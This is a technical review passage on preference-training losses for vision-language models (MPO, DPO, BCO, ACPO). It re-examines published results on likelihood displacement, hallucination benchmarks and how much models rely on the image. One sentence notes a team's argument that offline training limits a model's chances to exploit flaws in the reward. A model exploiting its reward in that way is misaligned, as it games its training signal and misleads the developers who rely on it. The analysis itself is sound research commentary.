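In the recurring gradient example, the chosen answer gains probability only if its total weight is more than 1.5 times the rejected answer's. The ratio is 1.07 at the start, so the chosen answer would lose probability, much as it does under DPO. At a margin of 4, the ratio is 1.87 and the chosen answer would gain probability. By this arithmetic, the chosen answer's probability falls early under MPO and then recovers, mainly because the supervised term keeps its weight while the other two terms shrink.

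### The comparison on M3CoT

To choose the parts of the loss, the team trained InternVL2-8B with different losses on preference pairs built from M3CoT, a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions about images in several subjects. They tested each model twice, once asking for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning. Before this training, the model scored 59.3% with direct answers and 57.0% with step-by-step reasoning. Supervised training on the chosen answers alone raised these scores to 65.7% and 68.5%.

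In the table, cDPO and RobustDPO are versions of DPO that allow for mislabelled pairs, and AOT is a preference loss based on optimal transport. The last row, with the supervised term, is MPO.

| Preference loss | Direct, loss alone | Step by step, loss alone | Direct, with supervised term | Step by step, with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75.8% | 72.7% | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| cDPO | 76.2% | 76.8% | 71.6% | 74.2% |
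| RobustDPO | 75.1% | 74.2% | 76.5% | 78.0% |
| AOT | 76.7% | 76.0% | 76.3% | 78.0% |
| BCO | 78.1% | 78.4% | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| DPO and BCO | 77.5% | 78.5% | 77.7% | 79.1% |

Adding the supervised term to DPO raised step-by-step accuracy by 6.2 points but direct accuracy by only 0.6. This is consistent with the supervised term fixing long answers that had broken down. If the 16.4% of unusable answers came from this test and counted as wrong, the DPO model got about 87% of its finished answers right, while the model trained with the supervised term got about 79% right overall. The questions the DPO model finished may have been easier, but these figures provide no evidence that the supervised term improved the reasoning.

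Wang, Chen and colleagues call the supervised term a key component for step-by-step reasoning. Their results support this for DPO but not in general. The term made cDPO worse and left BCO's step-by-step score unchanged. BCO alone came within 0.7 points of MPO. Sampling error could explain that gap, since it is about 0.9 points for a score near 79% even with 2,000 questions. Either absolute term, the classifier or the supervised loss, seems enough to fix DPO's problem on this data.

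When the team cut the supervised term's weight from 1 to 0.01, step-by-step answers became less accurate than direct ones. But when it combined DPO and BCO with no supervised term, step-by-step answers were more accurate. These findings are hard to reconcile unless other settings differed.

The choice of reference model also mattered. A version of DPO that replaces the reference model every few steps scored 75.9% with direct answers and 66.8% with step-by-step answers. The team concludes that the reference model should stay frozen. This result fits the displacement explanation, because if the reference's probabilities fell along with the trained model's, comparing the two would no longer show the earlier losses.

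### Reasoning and the image

The team then trained on the full preference set and compared MPO with supervised training on the same chosen answers. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images, and MMVet tests general skill at answering questions about them.

| Training | Answer style | M3CoT | MathVista | MMVet | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct | 59.3 | 58.3 | 54.2 | 86.9 |
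| None | Step by step | 57.0 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 82.9 |
| Supervised only | Direct | 63.9 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 86.5 |
| Supervised only | Step by step | 67.8 | 64.2 | 53.8 | 84.0 |
| MPO | Direct | 77.2 | 64.5 | 55.1 | 87.0 |
| MPO | Step by step | 79.2 | 67.0 | 56.2 | 88.1 |

With step-by-step answers, MPO beat supervised training by 11.4 points on M3CoT, 4.1 on POPE (a yes/no test of whether objects are present), and 2.8 on MathVista. The M3CoT gain is the largest, but the training data also included questions from M3CoT.

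The POPE gain mostly recovers an earlier loss. Before training, the model scored 4.0 points lower on POPE when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. MPO removed this drop, but direct answers improved by only 0.1 points. The model became less likely to make mistakes about objects over a long answer, which is a real gain in grounding for a model that reasons at length, but it did not become noticeably better at recognising objects when answering directly.

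The pairs may explain that gain, because many of the rejected answers contain text that the model wrote without seeing the image. In a separate test, the team kept an existing set of prompts and chosen answers and changed only how they made the rejected ones. When the model wrote half of each rejected answer without the image, the share of Object HalBench descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 18.4% before training to 7.6%. Three other methods of making rejected answers gave 9.1% to 10.5%. Keeping the first three-quarters of the original answer and writing only the rest without the image gave 11.6%. How the two answers differ therefore affects hallucination even when the chosen answers stay the same.

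Scores also rose on tasks without images. The preference set contains no text-only examples, yet the average over 13 text-only tests rose from 62.1 to 63.0, whereas it was 62.0 after supervised training. The largest increases were on tests of science theorems and instruction following.

MPO also does not lead on every benchmark with the full preference set. DPO with a supervised term scored higher than MPO on M3CoT (80.4) and MMVet (58.3), and BCO with a supervised term scored higher on POPE (88.5). MPO led both on mathematics, scoring 25.7 on the MathVision test against 23.4 and 18.8.

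### From last stage to warm-up

Later developers adopted the mixed loss for released models, usually to improve reasoning. *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it as the final training stage, after supervised fine-tuning, with about 300,000 pairs. MPO raised the average score on seven tests of reasoning about images by between 0.5 points, for the 1-billion-parameter model, and 4.5 points, for the 38-billion one. The gains were concentrated in mathematics. The largest model, with 78 billion parameters, rose from 74.0 to 79.0 on MathVista but stayed at 72.2 on MMMU, a test that spans many academic subjects.

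Zhu and colleagues credit MPO with improving accuracy. They argue that supervised training always shows the model correct preceding text, while in use the model continues from its own output, and that learning from good and bad samples narrows this gap. They also attribute the gain to the algorithm because the MPO data is a subset of the supervised data. That inference is weak, since the pairs also show which of the model's own answers were wrong, which supervised training does not.

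Skywork R1V2, a reasoning model from the same month, was trained with MPO and then with online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new answers during training and learns from their scores. In *Skywork R1V2*, Chris, Wei and colleagues (2025) credit MPO with reducing repetition and overthinking as well as hallucinations.

| Training | Hallucination rate | MMMU | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
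|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.1% | 71.6 | 54.6 | 70.0 |
| MPO | 8.7% | 73.2 | 60.6 | 79.0 |
| MPO, then online reinforcement learning | 9.1% | 73.6 | 62.6 | 78.9 |

Most of the gain over supervised fine-tuning came with MPO. The online stage added two points on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and slightly raised the hallucination rate. The hallucination figures are uncertain, because the paper gives the supervised model's rate as 18.4% in its text and 12.1% in its table. Chris and colleagues also found that a model can be overtrained with MPO. With one setting of the reward threshold, which controls how selective the preference learning is, MMMU accuracy peaked at 73.6% after 750 iterations and fell to 68.9% by iteration 2,420, even though the loss included a supervised term.

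*InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used MPO as a warm-up, running it on about 200,000 pairs before GSPO, an online algorithm applied without a reference model. The paper measured the training compute and the benefit on the 8-billion-parameter model, using the same average of seven reasoning tests for the benefit.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | GPU hours | Average reasoning score |
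|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.6 |
| MPO | About 300 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one round | About 5,500 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two rounds | About 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO | About 5,800 | 60.3 |

MPO achieved nearly three-quarters of the gain from one round of GSPO with about a twentieth of the compute. MPO followed by GSPO outperformed two rounds of GSPO while using half the compute. Across the eight model sizes, MPO added 1.7 to 3.7 points, and the online GSPO stage added a further 2.9 to 9.6.

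Wang, Gao and colleagues claim that this order of training brings stability, efficiency and a higher performance ceiling. The GPU hours support the efficiency claim, and the scores support the higher ceiling. The team argues that training is more stable because MPO learns from answers collected in advance, which limits the model's chances to exploit flaws in the reward, and because stronger models then train more smoothly online. This sense of stability is different from the absence of endless answers, and the claim rests on the team's observation of its own runs, without a reported measure.

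InternVL3.5 reasons better than InternVL3, but its answers are not consistently better grounded in the image. It scored lower on POPE, a hallucination test, at all five model sizes the two generations share, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. On HallusionBench, another hallucination test, it scored higher at three of the five. MPO alone can't explain the difference, because both generations used it and they also differ in language models, data and online training. But the InternVL team says that its focus on text and reasoning slightly impaired general image understanding.

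*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) and *LoopVL* (2026) describe systems that go directly from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, with no offline preference stage. Online training can correct displacement, because if probability moves to a bad answer, the model will start to produce that answer during training, and the reward can then lower its probability again. DPO on a fixed set of pairs has no such correction, so it depends more on terms that keep the chosen answer's probability from falling.

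## ACPO: testing whether falling probability weakens the use of the image

Likelihood displacement could harm grounding as well as stability, because the model may rely less on the picture if the words that describe it lose probability. In *ACPO*, Kaili Huang, Hongming Zhang and colleagues at SenseTime argue that this is a primary cause of hallucination in vision-language models. They call the effect "visual anchor collapse" and propose a loss, asymmetric constrained preference optimization (ACPO), to prevent it.

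Their argument has four steps:

1. DPO lowers the probability of chosen answers.
2. Much of that loss falls on words that describe the image. The chosen and rejected answers share many of these words, so pushing them down in one answer also pushes them down in the other.
3. The lost probability moves to words that the language prior favours.
4. The model hallucinates more.

The team measured reward traces, which give evidence about the fall in probability, and benchmark scores, which give evidence about hallucination. To support the claim that weaker use of the image links the two, the paper gives a theoretical argument and a case study of attention.

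### A weight that depends on answer length

ACPO uses the same formula as DPO-Shift, −log σ(*r_w* − *w r_l*), but recalculates the weight *w* during training instead of fixing it:

$$w = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r_w - \tau}{r_l},\; 0.3,\; 0.95\right), \qquad \tau = 0.1\,\big(|y_w| + |y_l|\big)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in an answer, and τ is a target margin that grows with this number. Clipping moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit. The optimiser treats *w* as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

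The target is stricter than the team's description suggests. They say that 0.1 per token makes the model about 1.105 times more confident in each token, which would be right if the reward were a plain log ratio. But their reward multiplies the log ratio by β, which they set to 0.1, so a reward of 0.1 per token makes the model about 2.7 times more confident.

Suppose both answers have 100 tokens, so the target is 20, and the rewards are 10 for the chosen answer and −20 for the rejected one. The weight is (10 − 20)/(−20) = 0.5, and the expression inside the sigmoid is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. It equals the target because the rejected reward cancels:

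$$r_w - \frac{r_w - \tau}{r_l}\, r_l = \tau$$

This holds for any rewards, as long as the clip is inactive. The gradient weight is σ(−τ) on the chosen answer and *w*σ(−τ) on the rejected one. With a target of τ = 20, these are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 1 × 10⁻⁹. ACPO halves the weight on the rejected answer, but both weights are too small for the pair to contribute to training.

The team describes the chosen reward as a "gradient-stable anchor", but unlike mDPO's anchor, it doesn't pull the chosen answer back up. If other pairs lower the chosen reward in the example from 10 to 5, *w* rises to 0.75, the expression inside the sigmoid stays at 20, and the loss is unchanged. ACPO's loss also differs little between the earlier states A and B, at 0.051 and 0.072 respectively for answers of this length.

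The weight behaves differently on short answers, as the table shows with invented rewards.

| Tokens in both answers | Target | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | *w* | Gradient weight, chosen | Gradient weight, rejected | Gradient weight on each under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 1 | −3 | 0.95 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | −20 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
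| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.076 |

If the rejected reward is negative and the pair is well short of its target, *w* is at its upper limit of 0.95. The loss is then exactly DPO-Shift with the same weight the team used for its DPO-Shift baseline. A long pair reaches its target only after its gradient has almost vanished, so the two methods should be nearly the same for long answers. A short pair reaches its target early. In the last row, ACPO pushes the rejected answer about as hard as DPO does and the chosen answer more than three times as hard, which resembles adding a supervised term.

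The formula also behaves oddly when the rejected reward is positive, because it pushes least against the rejected answer when that answer is gaining probability. With a chosen reward of 1, a rejected reward of 0.5 and a target of 20, the unclipped weight is −38, so ACPO uses its minimum of 0.3. The team analyzes only negative rejected rewards, which it considers the usual case. If rejected answers gain probability early in training, while gradients are still large, this could account for some of ACPO's higher chosen rewards.

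### Chosen answers fell from a peak but stayed above their start

The team trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3-Instruct, starting from checkpoints that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They froze the vision encoder and the connecting module and updated the language model for one pass through about 320,000 pairs.

Under DPO, the average chosen reward rose early, fell markedly after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the rejected reward ended near −25. Under ACPO, the chosen reward rose and stayed near +10, and the rejected reward ended near −20. The captions don't give the model size, but the paper's main example is the 14-billion-parameter version.

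*ACPO* presents the DPO trace as likelihood displacement, but by Razin and colleagues' formal definition it is the reverse. The average log probability of the chosen answers fell from its peak but still ended about 20 higher than under the reference model. The "Yes" token in one of Razin and colleagues' OLMo runs followed the same pattern. Some chosen answers may have ended less probable than under the reference model, but the paper reports only averages. mDPO's anchor has a weight of only 0.12 at a reward of 2, so it would already have become weak for a typical pair in this run.

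The average probably stayed positive because GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers for the captioning and description tasks. By the earlier KL identity, such answers have far more room to gain probability than the reference model's own. ACPO's final value of +10 would require the chosen answers to have an average log probability of −100 or lower under the reference model, so they must have been long or quite unlike what that model would write.

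In *LeanPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the video model LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B with DPO, and the rewards of both chosen and rejected answers dropped sharply. The log probability of chosen answers also fell faster than in a text-only run with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They suggest that the complexity of video makes displacement worse, but the two runs used different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of video.

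The source of the answers could matter more here too. Wang, Huang and colleagues note that earlier video work usually draws both answers in a pair from the model itself, which leaves the chosen reward little room to rise. They also found that LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave correct reference answers a lower probability per token than hallucinated answers. Correct answers from an outside source would therefore leave the chosen reward much more room to rise.

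### POPE scores beside the reward traces

If a fall in the probability of chosen answers weakens a model's grounding in the image, the methods that keep those answers most probable should hallucinate least. The table shows each method's probability trace and POPE score. The IPO loss pushes the margin towards a fixed target.

| Training | Chosen reward during training | POPE, 14B | POPE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
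| None | Zero by definition | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | Rises, then falls to about +2 | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | Hardly moves | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| DPO-Shift | Levels off at about half of ACPO's gain | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | Rises by about 8.5 and stays there | 89.22 | 89.32 |

The level of the chosen reward doesn't predict the 14B scores. Chosen answers were more probable under DPO than under the untrained model or IPO, yet DPO scored 1.6 points lower than the untrained model and 1.8 points lower than IPO. The margin doesn't predict the scores either, because DPO, DPO-Shift and ACPO all ended with a margin of about 27.

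A decline from a peak fits better. DPO was the only one of the four methods whose chosen reward fell substantially during training, and the only one that ended below the untrained 14B model. But that is a single case, and the 8B scores don't follow the same pattern, since IPO did worse than DPO and DPO-Shift did no better. The traces could differ between the two sizes, but the paper shows only one set.

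Some of these gaps are also small. POPE's standard version has 9,000 questions, so the sampling error of a score near 89 is at least 0.3 points. ACPO's lead of 0.22 over DPO-Shift is within that error, and its lead of 0.74 over the untrained model is modest. Its lead of 2.33 over DPO is clear. ACPO's gains over DPO on the key hallucination benchmarks are significant in the team's bootstrap test, which resamples the test questions but doesn't capture variation between training runs.

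Scores on reading text in images are also evidence against a general collapse in the use of the image. On the English part of OCRBench v2, DPO raised the 14B model's score from 0.456 to 0.479, close to ACPO's 0.485. The 8B model's score barely changed under DPO, from 0.464 to 0.462. A language prior helps little with text that appears only in the picture, so a model that had stopped using the image should have scored lower.

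DPO's lower POPE score could have other causes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues attribute unstable preference training to obviously wrong rejected answers, whose gradients stay large and misleading even when their loss is negligible. ACPO reduces the push against rejected answers, so if they are right, it would help even if chosen answers needed no protection. DPO may also have changed how readily the model says "yes", which a single POPE score can't show.

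### Which words lose probability, and which gain it

Whether the claim about image-based words holds depends on what the chosen and rejected answers share. In the toy model of Yuan and colleagues, words after the first difference lose probability, while the updates to a shared opening cancel out. SenseTime's data contain many shared openings, because some rejected answers continue a truncated version of the chosen one, so DPO should change the probability of those opening words little.

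In ACPO, when *w* is below 1, the upward push on the shared opening exceeds the downward push, leaving a fraction 1 − *w* of the upward push, or half at *w* = 0.5. If the loss covers the opening, ACPO therefore trains the model on GPT-4o's words much as supervised fine-tuning would. The chosen reward would then rise even if no image-based word had needed its probability restored.

The paper doesn't break the traces down by word, but Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each word depends on the image in *Not All Tokens See Equally*. They had Qwen2.5-VL-3B answer mathematical questions about pictures and, at every position, computed the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the image. Only a small minority of tokens depended strongly on the image. These included words that GPT-5 had marked as impossible to infer without seeing the picture.

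In image captions, words for objects that were present depended on the image more than hallucinated words did. This supports the idea that hallucinated words come from the language prior. But Ye and colleagues studied what a model writes and did not test whether DPO lowers the probability of image-dependent words in particular. A researcher could test this by computing the divergence for each token of a chosen answer before DPO and comparing it with the token's log ratio afterwards.

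Evidence on where the probability goes is equally indirect. Mouiche and Bahi found that a text model's own top choice gained probability under DPO, but in a vision-language model that choice could be either a word grounded in the image or a guess. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tests models on text and images that contradict each other. With the inputs in one order, the text's lead grew from 68.89 to 88.08 points after DPO on 1,834 pairs. In the other order, the image's lead shrank only from 68.47 to 65.57 points.

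The training data explains this apparent shift towards text. The pairs preferred the factually correct answer to one that followed a misleading image, so the model was learning to discount images. The result shows that preference training can change the balance between image and text, but it provides no evidence about displacement.

### Attention to the image

The SenseTime team also compared the DPO and ACPO models' attention to the image. Attention is how a model weights earlier parts of its input when it computes the next word, and the weights on the image's vectors can be added up at each step. In their example, the DPO model's attention spread out and shifted to the preceding text as the answer grew longer. The ACPO model's attention to the image was 4.66% higher on average and 13.9% higher at most.

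*ACPO* calls this example representative but describes the collapse as episodic, and doesn't report how often it happens. The two models also wrote their own answers, so the gap could come from differences in wording, since a word that names an object may draw more attention to the image than a connecting word does. Measuring both models on the same fixed text would remove that problem.

Even a reliable gap would be weak evidence of grounding. Zhang, Li and colleagues report in *Grounding Hallucination in Perceptual Processing via Calibration Direct Preference Optimization* that vision-language models often attend to the correct region of an image and still give the wrong answer. Low attention to the image late in an answer doesn't prove that the model is ignoring it either, because the model's representations of earlier words may already contain the visual information it needs.

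### The private data and the ablation

SenseTime hasn't released its 320,000 pairs, and the team lists this as a limitation. The pairs come from three sources:

- For captions and descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers with full access to the image. The model being trained produced the rejected ones, sometimes without the image.
- For multiple-choice questions and text reading, the team sampled at least 32 answers per prompt and sorted them with automatic rules.
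- For formatting tasks, they paired answers that followed an instruction with answers that didn't.

This mixture makes the results hard to attribute. The 14B model's largest quoted gain is on MM-IFEval, an instruction-following test, where the untrained model scored 0.480, DPO 0.500 and ACPO 0.570. The paper groups this test with its hallucination benchmarks, although following a format doesn't require better use of the image.

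The team also had Gemini compare the models' answers to held-out prompts, and it preferred ACPO's to every baseline's. But the team gave Gemini the dataset's chosen answer as the gold standard, so it had the same bias as the judge in the DPO-Shift comparisons. The paper describes these reference answers as human-annotated, but it attributes the training data to GPT-4o and automatic rules.

The ablation adds little on the central claim.

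| Version of the loss, InternVL3-14B | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACPO | 0.830 | 89.22 |
| *w* fixed at 1 | 0.830 | 86.89 |
| Constant target instead of a length-based one | 0.808 | 88.51 |

With *w* fixed at 1, ACPO is plain DPO, so this row repeats the DPO result from the main comparison, with the same POPE score. The last row is more informative. If its constant target is β, as the label in the paper suggests, the target is only 0.1 and most pairs pass it almost at once. The weight then drops to 0.3, which should protect the chosen answer more than full ACPO does, yet both scores fell. The paper gives no reward trace for this version, so it is unclear whether chosen answers were more probable than under full ACPO.

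The comparison also doesn't test mDPO's reward anchor, DPO-Positive or a supervised term on the same data, though these remedies aim most directly at the chosen answer.

### Scoring the same answer with and without the image

A direct test would measure how much the image contributes to an answer's probability, before and after training. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, define the quantity it needs. For a fixed answer *y*, the image's contribution is

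$$\ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid m, q) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)$$

where the second term scores the same words without the image. The gap between the two answers' log probabilities then splits into a part from the text and a part from the image:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)} + \big[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\big]$$

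The table applies this to the motorcycle pair, with invented log probabilities.

| Model | Chosen, with image | Chosen, without | Rejected, with image | Rejected, without | Text part | Image part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −8 | −14 | −10 | −9 | −5 | 7 |
| Trained model C | −12 | −18 | −30 | −29 | 11 | 7 |
| Trained model D | −12 | −13 | −30 | −30 | 17 | 1 |

Models C and D assign the same probabilities when given the image, so their DPO and anchor losses are the same. The chosen answer's log probability has fallen by 4 in both models. Model C still uses the image as much as the reference model did, whereas model D has learned to prefer "No one" from the question alone. Visual anchor collapse predicts that DPO produces models like D and that protecting the chosen answer prevents this.

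To test the prediction, a team would train two models on the same pairs, one with the anchor and one without, and score a few hundred held-out pairs under both. It should also score the answers with the image swapped for a different real photograph, because a model may behave strangely when it receives no image or a blank one.

Ordinary accuracy can't replace this test. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that InternVL3-9B, from the same family as ACPO's test models, kept about half its accuracy on open-ended questions when it received no image. The paper also reports that the ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them was similar on two benchmarks, 0.83 and 0.85, but after a correction for guessing it was 0.27 on one and 0.66 on the other.

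No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the comparison on models trained with and without an anchor. Several come close.

Feng and colleagues compared LLaVA's internal representations of 200 images with its representations of copies that lacked the key content. The two sets largely overlapped both before and after DPO, so the insensitivity to missing content didn't begin with preference training, and DPO may simply have failed to correct it. That fits mDPO's no-image control, in which plain DPO did about as well without images as with them.

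Their own loss adds an image contrast but has no anchor and no reference model. In their tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with this loss hallucinated in 4.3% of Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 13.3% for the model that Yang, Luo and colleagues trained with an anchor. It also mentioned more of the objects that were present (52.3% against 43.3%). The two models had different training data, but the result suggests that low hallucination doesn't require an anchor. As another safeguard, the loss stops pushing a pair apart once the gap in average log probability per token reaches 1.5.

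In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much the margin grows when the model also receives an accurate caption. The growth was close to zero after they trained Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO and with each of two related losses, and they conclude that such training is "context-blind".

The margin is measured against the reference model, so a value of zero means that the caption matters as much as it did before training. If DPO had eroded the use of context, the margin should have become clearly negative, but it stayed near zero or slightly below it throughout training. However, the team removed only the caption when measuring and left the image in place, so the result doesn't settle whether DPO changes the use of the image.

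The closest evidence comes from pathology. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about tissue slides, with the slide and with a blank image. Their evidence score multiplies accuracy with the slide by the share of the errors made with the blank image that the slide removes. A model with 67.35% accuracy with the slide and 57.76% with the blank image scores 15.29. They also replaced the slide with one showing the opposite finding and measured how much the answer probabilities changed.

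The experiments started from one supervised model and trained it for 2,000 more steps with different losses. In the mDPO-style pairs, the damaged image was the same slide with relevant parts removed, while the real pairs used another patient's slide with the opposite finding.

| Further training | Evidence score | Change in answer probabilities after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.70 | 0.072 |
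| Supervised only | 12.55 | 0.084 |
| Supervised and mDPO-style pairs | 13.94 | 0.090 |
| Supervised and real pairs | 15.29 | 0.108 |
| mDPO-style pairs only | 13.88 | 0.067 |
| Real pairs only | 16.69 | 0.190 |

Supervised training raises the probability of correct answers, as an anchor does, but on its own it left the evidence score unchanged. Removing it from the mDPO-style run barely changed the score, and the run with real pairs scored higher without it. But the runs without it also made about four times as many updates on pairs, and the confidence intervals of the evidence scores, roughly three points either way, overlap in every row. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues didn't report whether correct answers lost probability in any run, so these results are about the effect of a supervised term on image use, and the effect of displacement can't be determined from them.
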